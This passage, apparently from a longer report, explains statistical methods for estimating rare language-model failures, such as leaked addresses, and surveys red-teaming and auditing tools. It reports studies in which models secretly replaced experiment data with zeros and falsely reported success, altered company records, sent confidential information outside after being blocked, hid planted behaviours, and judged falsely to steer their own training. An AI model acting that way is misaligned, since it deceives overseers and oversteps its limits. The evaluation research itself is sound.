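The office can make a promise about one prompt by sampling many answers to it, as Mohandas does, but it can't do this for every prompt. It could also test important groups separately. To show that the failure rate among callers who claim to be carers is below 0.03%, it would need 10,000 tests of such callers with no failures. If they make up one call in 1,000, a random sample of 10,000 calls includes only about ten of them, and ten tests with no failures show only that the rate is below 26%.

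Jawad and colleagues tested judges against attackers who could vary a request many times and needed to succeed only once. A judge whose instructions came from an ordinary optimiser missed 37% of attacks in the standard test, but about 80% when attackers had 40 tries. A judge using the most cautious certified instructions missed at most 7%, even after 100 tries. This experimental result is encouraging, but the certificate does not cover repeated attacks.

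### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Civil aviation requires the most critical aircraft systems to have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli pointed out that testing software for long enough to demonstrate such a rate is infeasible. By the rule of three, it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also considered running several independently written programs and taking a majority vote. The calculated failure rate would be tiny if the programs rarely failed together, but showing that they rarely do would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

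Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. They argued that after a long period without failures, and with no other strong evidence, one has only about an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures. The starting assumption that every failure rate is equally plausible gives the same result for the benefits assistant. After $n$ clean tests, the probability of $n$ more is

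$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1} \approx \frac{1}{2}.$$

So 10,000 clean tests, taken alone, would justify an even bet that the next 10,000 calls will be clean.

Language models are easier to test than aircraft because many copies can run at once. If each test cost one cent, three million tests would cost $30,000, which a large company could easily afford. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion would take three billion tests and cost $30 million, and the oracle would have to recognise a single leak among all those answers.

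Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same argument to the tests that AI companies publish before releasing a model. A run of 520 prompts with no failures is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. If the lower rate is half the higher one, and the higher one is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts with no failures can't double the odds in favour of the lower rate. Kaur concludes that current tests are adequate for common kinds of harm but fall short by several orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones.

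Using more than a pass or fail from each test can help estimate a failure rate, but it requires another assumption. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) estimates how often small random changes to an input would alter a classifier's verdict. The method measures how close the second-choice answer comes to winning and fits a bell curve to those scores, transforming them first if necessary. On networks small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were within 1% of the true value. For the benefits office, an error of one percentage point would be more than 30 times the upper limit on the failure rate that it already has from 10,000 tests without a failure.

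A single better-aimed test can provide as much evidence as thousands of random prompts. Kaur gives a hypothetical example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If one such attack fails, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. It would take about 4,400 random prompts without a failure to raise the odds that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by the same factor. To use this reasoning, the office would need to know how often the attack succeeds against assistants that leak, which it could learn only by trying the attack on assistants already known to leak.

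## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

When the benefits assistant passes a test, the result doesn't show how likely it was to fail. The assistant will usually pass whether a question makes it reveal an address once in 100 tries or once in 100 million. Researchers have developed ways to measure the difference without waiting for a failure. Some use the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, and others change how testers sample answers.

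The office might want to know how often one fixed question, asked repeatedly, would produce an address, or how likely the riskiest of next year's 200,000 questions is to produce one. It can't infer much about one of these from the other, and neither gives the year's total risk. If every question had a one in 100,000 chance of revealing an address, no single question would look dangerous, but there would be an 86% chance of at least one leak during the year.

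Testing a prompt once can miss failures that appear when it is sampled many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with greedy decoding, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when it sampled 10,000 answers to each. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 1.6% to 63.9%. Some of the increase may come from the judge's errors, since a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the requests as failures even if every answer were harmless. However, Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9% with the same judge, so errors at that rate can't have affected every model.

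Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave an early formal statement of the problem by asking how often a random input would make a model choose one particular token under greedy decoding. If the probability is far below $1/n$, $n$ ordinary samples almost always contain no such case, so the measured rate is zero whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. Later work studied whole answers and models that sample their tokens.

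### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of prompts to forecast the worst prompt in a much larger set. The method has four steps:

1. Testers draw prompts at random from the distribution they expect in use and measure each prompt's elicitation probability $p$.
2. They convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which is higher for more dangerous prompts.
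3. They take the ten highest scores and note what share of the prompts scored at least that high. With 1,000 prompts, the shares run from one in 1,000 to ten in 1,000. They then fit a straight line, $\ln(\text{share}) = a\psi + b$.
4. To forecast the worst of $n$ prompts, they set the share to $1/n$ and extend the line to find the score, $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$. The forecast probability is $e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$.

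Suppose the office measures 1,000 random questions. The most dangerous has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing an address, and the tenth most dangerous has a chance of one in a million. If the line passes through those two points, the forecasts are:

| Number of calls | Forecast for the most dangerous question |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | leaks 1 time in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | leaks 1 time in 460 |
| 100,000 | leaks 1 time in 60 |
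| 1 million | leaks 1 time in 15 |

On a straight line, each tenfold increase in calls multiplies the exponent of the probability by a constant factor, which is two-thirds in this example. The exponent goes from −6 for the tenth-ranked question to −4 for the top one, then to −2.67 at 10,000 calls and −1.78 at 100,000. The assistant would almost certainly pass if the office asked each of the 1,000 questions once, but the forecast for 100,000 calls includes a question that leaks about once in 60 tries.

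To measure such small probabilities without many samples, Jones and colleagues mostly chose one harmful sentence and calculated how likely the model was to write it by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. They did this for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 model-written requests about each. They then checked forecasts from small subsets of the requests against results from larger subsets.

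Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, with 100 to 1,000 requests in the small set and 10,000 to 90,000 in the large one, the figure was 72% and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The forecasts outside the factor of ten must therefore have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average.

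For the address rule, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. The method underestimated the worst prompt in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated it in 72%.

Counting only one fixed sentence can miss answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and counted any answer that contained a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would produce such an answer more than half the time.

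They also forecast the chance that at least one of $n$ prompts produces a failure when each is asked once, which is $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce a failure. Forecasts based on 1,000 requests had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve.

### Why a forecast is not a limit

The $3/n$ limit from random sampling holds whatever the pattern of failures, provided that the tests are independent and come from the right distribution. The forecast also depends on the most dangerous prompts continuing the straight line formed by the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values, gives some reason to expect this, because it shows that the highest values from many distributions approach one of three patterns, one of which corresponds to a straight line.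 Jones and colleagues assume that this pattern applies and that the test set is large enough to show it.

A hidden trigger could make the line's forecast wrong. Suppose one call in 50,000 contains a phrase that always releases the address. A random set of 1,000 questions has a 98% chance of missing it. If it does, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary questions and contain no evidence of the trigger. The forecast for 100,000 calls might still be one leak in 60 tries, even though those calls would probably include the phrase.

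The ten scores also depend on which prompts were in the test set, and Jones and colleagues give no margin of error for their forecasts. They assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, but an attacker who adapts to the assistant would not. They checked the method on sets of prompts up to 1,000 times larger than the test set, while large deployments handle billions of prompts.

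A forecast can still give the office good reason to delay the launch if it predicts that some question will cause a leak once in 60 tries. A reassuring forecast is weaker evidence, because the test set may have contained no prompts of the dangerous kind.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoids extrapolation by estimating the probability of a rare event in stages. To estimate how often a prompt produces an extremely long answer, the program first finds a length that a fixed share of answers exceed, such as a tenth. It then tries variations on the prompts that produced those longer answers, finds a length that a tenth of the new answers exceed, and repeats the process. Four steps, each with a probability of one in ten, reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000.

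The program needs only the text of the answers, so it also worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights are not public. But it builds its prompts from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use. The program also needs a way to measure how close an answer is to failure. It can do this for the length of an answer, but not as easily for the appearance of an address, because an answer usually either contains one or doesn't.

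### Making a rare failure common

For one fixed prompt, ordinary sampling is slow. If the carer's question produces an address once in a million answers, testers need about 100 million answers to see 100 leaks and estimate the rate to within about 10%. Importance sampling needs far fewer. Testers draw answers from a different model, called the proposal, in which leaks are common, and then correct for the difference:

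$$\hat f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the answers from the proposal, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the oracle counts the answer as a failure and 0 otherwise. Each answer has weight $p(x_i)/q(x_i)$, where $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the original model would give the answer and $q(x_i)$ is the probability that the proposal gives it.

Suppose the proposal makes every leaking answer 100,000 times as likely as the original does. The leak probability rises from $10^{-6}$ to one in ten, and each leak has a weight of $10^{-5}$. Among 1,000 answers, about 100 leak, so the estimate is

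$$\frac{100 \times 10^{-5}}{1{,}000} = 10^{-6}.$$

The random error is about 10%, as it was with 100 million ordinary answers.

Angell and colleagues used altered versions of their five models as proposals. Their estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. They could estimate a probability of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 answers. The comparison with ordinary sampling is rough for probabilities this small, because the reference figures came from 10,000 ordinary answers, which would contain only about one failure. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

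A good estimate for one wording of a request may be a poor guide to another. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for the original wording and $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ for the most dangerous rewording. The lower figure may be an underestimate, since 1,000 answers from a proposal can easily miss the main ways a model fails. However, ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner.

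Estimates for many prompts can also help forecast the worst case among new ones. If a share $F$ of prompts have an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ random prompts exceeds $\tau$ is $1-F^n$. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of the reworded requests, and their forecasts closely matched the worst cases among the other 70%. They split the rewordings at random, so both groups would have contained versions of the same requests. Predicting the worst of next year's calls from last year's would be harder, because the requests themselves could differ.

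### Failures the proposal doesn't reach

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the proposal makes only some kinds of failure common. Suppose half the assistant's leaks give the address in figures, as "14 Mill Lane", and half give it in words, as "fourteen Mill Lane". Each kind has a probability of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The proposal gives the address in figures in a tenth of its answers and never in words.

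Each leak in figures now has a weight of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, so 100 leaks among 1,000 answers produce an estimate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, half the true value. The calculated error is still about 10%. A million answers would reduce it to 0.3%, but the estimate would still be about half the true value.

If the proposal can produce every answer, the estimate is correct on average, but the office will probably do only one run, and a single run can be far off. Suppose the proposal gives the address in words once in ten million answers, and each such answer has a weight of 5. About one run in 10,000 would include one, and the estimated leak probability from that run would be 0.5%, which is 5,000 times too high. Nearly all the other runs would give about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is half the true value.

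Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. A common check on importance sampling is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which falls when a few answers have most of the weight. In the example, all 100 leaks have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 100, the highest possible value. Yang and colleagues stress that the weights of the sampled answers cannot guarantee that the proposal covers failures it has not produced.

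They tested their method on 319 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as $10^{-9}$. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. Even if the token never appears in a sample, testers can work out how likely it was by adding up its chances at each step. For events rarer than $10^{-7}$ in the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates based on 128 answers were within a factor of about 15 of the true value. The method needed over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling, including the computation used to train the proposal.

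For more common events, that training can use more computation than it saves. In one test, the event was three particular words appearing in order, which happened about once in 10,000 texts. The method used 2.4 times as much computation as ordinary sampling. A leaked address is also harder to define than a single token, and nobody has an independent figure for its probability to check the estimate against.

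Estimators can err in either direction. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for the problem set by Wu and Hilton, using very small models and probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. Methods that searched for inputs leading to the rare token often found none and gave an estimate of zero. Another method, which recombined parts of the network's internal activations, tended to overestimate. It scored well when underestimates were penalised heavily, but less well in most comparisons that treated both errors alike. The benefits office would probably prefer overestimates, because an unnecessary investigation does less harm than a leaked address.

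### Sampling more of the promising answers

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted weighted-ensemble sampling from physics. The program generates many answers at once, all from the unaltered model, and pauses at intervals to devote more computation to those that seem to be heading towards a failure.

Suppose the program starts 1,000 answers to the carer's question, each representing 0.1% of the total probability. After five tokens, 990 have begun to refuse and ten have begun "The address we have". The program replaces each group with 500 copies of answers chosen at random from that group. The ten promising answers together represented 1% of the probability, so each of the 500 copies made from them represents 0.002%. The 500 refusals share the other 99%. The original model then continues all 1,000 answers.

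At the end, the program adds up the probability that the leaking answers represent. If five of the 500 copies reveal the address, the estimate is $5 \times 0.002\% = 0.01\%$. An ordinary sample of 1,000 answers would contain a leak this rare only about one time in ten.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the program groups the answers, but poor groups make it vary more. They tested the method on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best groupings made the method about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. For these, the program used the network's internal activations early in the story, when the text contained few clues, and a toxicity score later. With the toxicity score alone, the method was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling, and with random groups the estimate was zero in 91% of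 runs.

Even for the best versions, with 14,336 stories per run, the typical variation between runs was larger than the probability being estimated. The averages over 40 runs came within 1–4% of the reference value, but this was partly luck, because errors of around 25% would have been normal with that much variation.

Weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes. The office might decide after testing that a postcode alone counts as a leak. A proposal designed to produce full addresses may rarely produce a postcode on its own, so its old answers would give too low an estimate. The weighted-ensemble answers come from the original model, so the program can check them again under the new definition. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for a toxic story so that about six times as many stories counted, estimates from reused importance samples were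 about 60% too low, while weighted-ensemble estimates were off by 1–14%.

### Adding up the failures in a tree of answers

All the possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds a token. Nazeri and colleagues search this tree for failures and add up the probabilities of those they find.

Suppose the search finds that the assistant would begin its answer "14 Mill Lane" with probability $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$, and "It's 14 Mill Lane" with probability $3 \times 10^{-6}$. No answer can begin both ways, so the total probability of a leak is at least the sum, $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$. The search doesn't need to continue either branch, because later words can't undo the leak. Finding other openings that leak the address would raise this lower bound.

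The sum is guaranteed to be a lower bound on what the oracle counts as a failure. This doesn't depend on a 95% confidence level, and a poor search only makes the bound lower. If the oracle misses some real leaks, as the office's script does when an address is written in words, the sum is still a lower bound on real leaks. It could be too high only if the oracle flags harmless answers. In three of the experiments by Nazeri and colleagues, the oracle searched for listed words, so a refusal that mentioned one of them would have counted as a failure.

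For a harmful request to Llama 3.2 3B, with the decoder limited to the ten likeliest tokens at each step, the results were:

| Temperature | Certain lower bound | Upper limit from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $3.8 \times 10^{-19}$ | 3.8% |
| 0.4 | $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$ | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | $7.8 \times 10^{-8}$ | 4.7% |
| 0.8 | $6.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | 4.9% |
| 1.0 | $4.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 5.2% |

Each search generated only 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no failures, so its lower limit was zero. The upper limits come from 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals, and they are high because 1,000 tokens make only about 70 short answers. At temperature 1.0, the upper limit is more than 100,000 times the search's lower limit, and the true probability could lie anywhere between them. The search's lower limit fell slightly between temperatures 0.8 and 1.0, but that doesn't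 show that the model became safer, because the search may just have found a smaller share of the failures.

Some of the bounds were too small to matter. For a request to Phi-4, they ranged from zero to about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. Even so, the search found an unlikely token that ordinary sampling would almost never have found. The token was still among the model's ten most likely choices, and it reliably led to harmful answers.

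### Examples can prove danger but not safety

A tree can also give a guaranteed upper bound, but only if the search accounts for nearly all the probability. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes a search that keeps the most likely tokens at each step and assigns the probability of the discarded branches to an "unknown" state. Any unknown answer might be a failure, so a guaranteed upper bound has to include the probability of all of them.

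The unknown share grows quickly. If the search keeps 99.9% of the probability at each step, it has discarded 9.5% after 100 tokens. Even if every answer it examined were harmless, it could prove only that the failure probability was at most 9.5%. To prove that an address leaks less than once in a million answers, the search would have to discard less than a millionth of the total probability, which usually leaves far too many branches to examine.

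A few leaking branches are therefore enough to prove that a prompt is dangerous, while proving that it is safe requires an argument about all the rest. If the office will not accept a leak probability above $10^{-6}$ for any one question, the assistant fails when the lower bound is $2 \times 10^{-5}$. If the lower bound is only $10^{-9}$, the true probability could still be on either side of the limit.

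Importance sampling and weighted ensembles give estimates that are never negative and, with a correct oracle, never too high on average, even if the proposal misses some kinds of failure. By Markov's inequality, such an estimate has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true value. Testers can therefore divide it by 20 to get a lower limit with 95% confidence, as long as they fixed the proposal before drawing the answers. In the example where the proposal never wrote addresses in words, the estimate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ gives a lower limit of $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$, which is below the true value. With either method, multiplying the estimate by 20 does not give an upper limit, because the estimate could be too low by any factor.

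The failures a search finds can be useful even when its estimate of their probability is poor. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) treats estimating the probability of rare events and exploring what they look like as separate tasks. A developer could use the leaking answers as examples in further training. If a new search then found almost no leaks, either the assistant would have become safer or its remaining leaks would take forms the search had missed.

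## Language models that write and run tests of other language models

The contractor could use another language model to search for leaks. It would invent callers, talk to the assistant and read its answers. Such a model can find far more failures than people who write questions by hand. But it looks for questions that are likely to cause leaks, so the number of failures it finds doesn't measure how often real callers would cause them.

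*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) is an early example. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults.) One model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion weights answered them, and a classifier decided whether each answer was offensive. At first, the question writer continued a text that began "List of questions to ask someone". Of half a million questions produced this way, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive answer.

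The researchers then trained the question writer with a reward for each offensive answer the chatbot gave. The failure rate rose to over 40%, although the chatbot hadn't changed. By then, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

Both percentages are correct, but each applies only to the distribution of questions produced by one question writer. Real users ask different things, so neither percentage is the rate at which the chatbot would offend them.

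### Petri and Bloom

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a program that tests models in whole conversations. A person starts it with a seed instruction, which is a short description of what to test. The benefits office might write "See whether the assistant gives a client's address to someone who claims to be the client's carer." Petri then works in three steps:

1. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario. It invents the caller and the client, writes the assistant's standing instructions and makes up what the client database returns.
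2. The auditor talks to the target, which is the model under test, and adapts to its replies. If the target refuses, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
3. A judge scores the transcript on qualities such as deception, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 scenarios. On an overall score for misaligned behaviour, which runs from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with about 0.15, slightly ahead of GPT-5. The worst models scored about 0.44. Anthropic called the results very provisional and said that 111 scenarios were too few to explore many unusual cases.

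Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181, and made the conversations more realistic. Two auditor models from different companies ran every scenario on each target, and three judge models from different companies scored the transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often about things it had done without being asked. Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on the "largely arbitrary" number of scenarios that could bring out a given behaviour.

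*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in May that the nonprofit Meridian Labs had taken over Petri's development. Anthropic wanted the tool to be independent of any AI company so that people would trust its results. In the current version, a conversation can last up to 30 turns by default and a judge can score it on 38 qualities, according to Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*.

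*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one behaviour in depth, whereas Petri explores many. A model studies a description of the behaviour and writes many scenarios designed to bring it out. Another model plays the user in each scenario, without going back to retry, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. Bloom reports the share of conversations that score at least 7, which is an average over many scenarios rather than the elicitation probability of a single prompt.

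Bloom's figure can depend heavily on which model plays the user. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues gave a model the habit of becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. With most models playing the user, the altered model scored about six points higher than the normal version, but with GPT-5 the difference was about one point. The researchers therefore advise publishing Bloom's results together with the settings that produced them.

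### Forty failures in 200 scenarios

Suppose the contractor runs Petri on 200 scenarios about addresses, and the assistant reveals the address in 40 of them. Once someone has checked the transcripts, these failures prove that the assistant can leak addresses. The office can't use them to estimate how often it will, because the auditor designed the scenarios to make the assistant fail. If the 200 scenarios were a random sample of calls, the office could estimate a failure rate of 20%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 26%.

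For example, the caller might pose as a carer in all 200 scenarios, and the assistant might leak in a fifth of such calls. If one real call in 1,000 comes from someone posing as a carer, the office's 200,000 calls a year will produce 40 leaks. If only one in a million does, there will be one leak every 25 years. The audit's results would be the same in both cases.

The 20% also depends on how hard the auditor tried to make the assistant fail. An auditor that kept reusing its best approach might have made the assistant fail in 150 scenarios. If the auditor can go back and retry, a scenario counted as a failure may include several attempts that didn't make the assistant fail.

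Importance sampling also deliberately makes failures more common, but it corrects for this by weighting each result. To do the same, the office would need to know how likely the auditor and a real caller each were to produce a given conversation, and nobody knows the probability for real callers. The office could instead work out what the 40 failures have in common and count similar calls in its logs.

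### Counting failures after a search

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for serious failures in models that work as agents, with access to files and messages. They invented workplace scenarios, ran them in Petri, and revised them until they found striking failures. To estimate how often the failures occurred, they then held each scenario constant and ran it 20 times on each model, with GPT-5.5 as the judge.

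In one scenario, the agent works at an AI company and objects to an experiment its team has decided to run. As this agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted the change only when a colleague asked directly. In another scenario, a company founder wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. In a third, the agent has evidence that its employer is publishing a misleading safety result.

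| Scenario | Behaviour counted | Highest counts | Models with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed experiment | Secretly changing the work | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20; Kimi K2.6, 1 of 20 | 10 of 12 |
| Hidden payment | Altering company records | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20; Grok 4.3, 19 of 20 | 2 of 13 |
| Misleading safety result | Sending confidential information outside | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | 6 of 13 |

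For 11 failures in 20 runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate is 34% to 74%. This interval allows for chance differences between runs of the same scenario, but not for the judge's mistakes or for how rarely such a situation would arise at work. Even if none of the 20 runs had failed, the upper limit on the failure rate for that scenario would be about 14%.

Comparisons between models can also mislead. Lynch and colleagues developed the experiment scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they may have missed weaknesses in other models. They warn that a low failure rate may just mean they didn't find the version of the scenario that would make a model fail.

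The third scenario shows how much the results depend on the version of a scenario. In an earlier run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email confidential results to outside auditors. When the system blocked the email, the model helped a hesitant employee post a question about the results in a channel that researchers at other companies could read. Yet in the 20 runs for the frequency estimate, the model never sent anything outside the company. Lynch and colleagues attribute this partly to a revision of the scenario, since versions with a more active employee had produced higher rates.

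### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures sets no upper limit on the failure rate. The assistant may be safe, or the auditor may be bad at finding leaks. To tell these apart, the office needs to know the search's power, which is the probability that it would find a flaw if one existed.

Researchers can measure power by planting flaws and checking how many an auditor finds, much as programmers use mutants to check their tests. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behave normally with everyone else. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents that described it, and used two methods of training the models not to confess, which made 56 models.

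An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Audit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| With access to Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| With the best extra tool | 58.0% |
| Average over all tools, easiest kind of model | 51.3% |
| Average over all tools, hardest kind of model | 22.2% |

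The best tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The models that were hardest to test had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing it.

Petri's transcripts helped the investigator identify some behaviours but not others. The investigator found a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, up from 17 without them. But for a model that withheld information to protect animals, successful runs fell from 60 to 37. The investigator relied too much on Petri's summaries and asked fewer questions of its own. Petri's standard seeds also focused on a fairly narrow set of situations, many of them opportunities for sabotage.

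To see what such rates are worth, suppose one assistant in ten has a serious flaw, and an audit finds that flaw with probability $d$ and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the assistant has the flaw falls to

$$\frac{0.1(1-d)}{0.1(1-d)+0.9}.$$

A clean audit lowers the probability from 10% to 6.7% if the audit's power is 35.5%, to 4.5% if its power is 58%, and to about 0.6% if its power is 95%. AuditBench can't measure how often its investigator would wrongly flag a harmless model, because every model in the test had a planted behaviour.

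Repeating a weak audit helps less than its average success rate would suggest, because the average combines flaws that are easy to find with others that the investigator almost always misses. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, 16 runs would almost certainly find any behaviour at least once, and usually several times. But in one group of models, ordinary questioning identified a bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs.

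Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to find reliably. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, using an unaltered Qwen3-14B for comparison. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unaltered model. Sheshadri and colleagues got their main results from models based on Llama, so this screening doesn't directly explain the misses in their study. Anyone who measures power with planted flaws should first confirm that the flaws are present.

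An audit can detect considerably more when a person reviews its results. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind trial in which an auditor was given five models, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. Petri's automatic report identified one of the three. A researcher who spent up to two hours with the results classified all five correctly. The summaries of individual conversations nearly always mentioned the sabotage, but this evidence disappeared when Petri condensed about 2,100 conversations into averages and a report. Someone at the benefits office should also read the worst transcripts, because an average score could easily hide a single leaked address.

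Finding all three of three saboteurs is encouraging, but it shows with 95% confidence only that the power, or chance of catching a saboteur, is above 37%. Even that assumes future saboteurs will be like these three, which were not trained to hide what they did. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an earlier auditing agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours.

An auditor's power to detect planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that deliberately training a model on one behaviour leaves traces that could make that behaviour unusually easy to detect. *ANCHOR* (2026) also warns that existing auditors either refuse to play malicious users with catastrophic aims or fail to get harmful results, which makes the target look safer than it is.

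### Judges with the target's blind spots

If the auditor, the target and the judge come from the same family of models, they may share weaknesses. The auditor might not try the approach that works on the target, and the judge might miss the resulting leak. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Petri's judges were often based on the same underlying models as its targets. Moving Petri to a nonprofit does not change which models people run in it.

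Most of the direct evidence concerns judges. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four older families of open models judge which of two answers was better. A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family. Gemma's answers got 54.3% support from the Gemma judge and 45.9% from the other three. All four judges favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Spotting a leak is a different task from choosing the better answer, so the size of the bias may differ there.

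*MHSafeEval* (2026) found no such favouritism when judge models from OpenAI and Google looked for harmful replies by AI counsellors. The two judges agreed on about 60% of verdicts for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 counsellors. Each figure had a margin of error of about four points, so the comparison could have missed a bias as small as the one Awuni and colleagues found.

Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth about

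$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items. With independent errors, the expected number was less than one.

A judge can also recognise the correct verdict and give a different one. Lynch and colleagues showed judges 18 transcripts in which a Claude model refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help maintain a surveillance system. The judges had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions. The correct verdict was "non-compliant", but the prompt said that the company would use any transcript with that label to train future models not to refuse in this way.

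Under the first prompt, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases as a judge, while judges from four other companies were wrong in 1% to 14% of cases. When the prompt attached the training consequence to the opposite label, Claude Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. Some judges' written reasoning included the claim that an accurate label would train away the right behaviour.

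The transcripts involved values that Claude models are especially likely to defend, so other companies' judges might do worse on different subjects. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced the Claude judges' error rates to between about 7% and 23%, and several of these judges often declined to give a label. Petri's auditor had the same problem when the researchers asked it to label its own audits. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the auditor, all ten labels were wrong.

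A judge might similarly pass a response in which the benefits office's assistant gives an address to a caller who sounds like a worried carer. Using a judge from another model family would reduce this risk. So would using the office's script, because its result doesn't depend on how the caller sounds.

### How well judges agree with people

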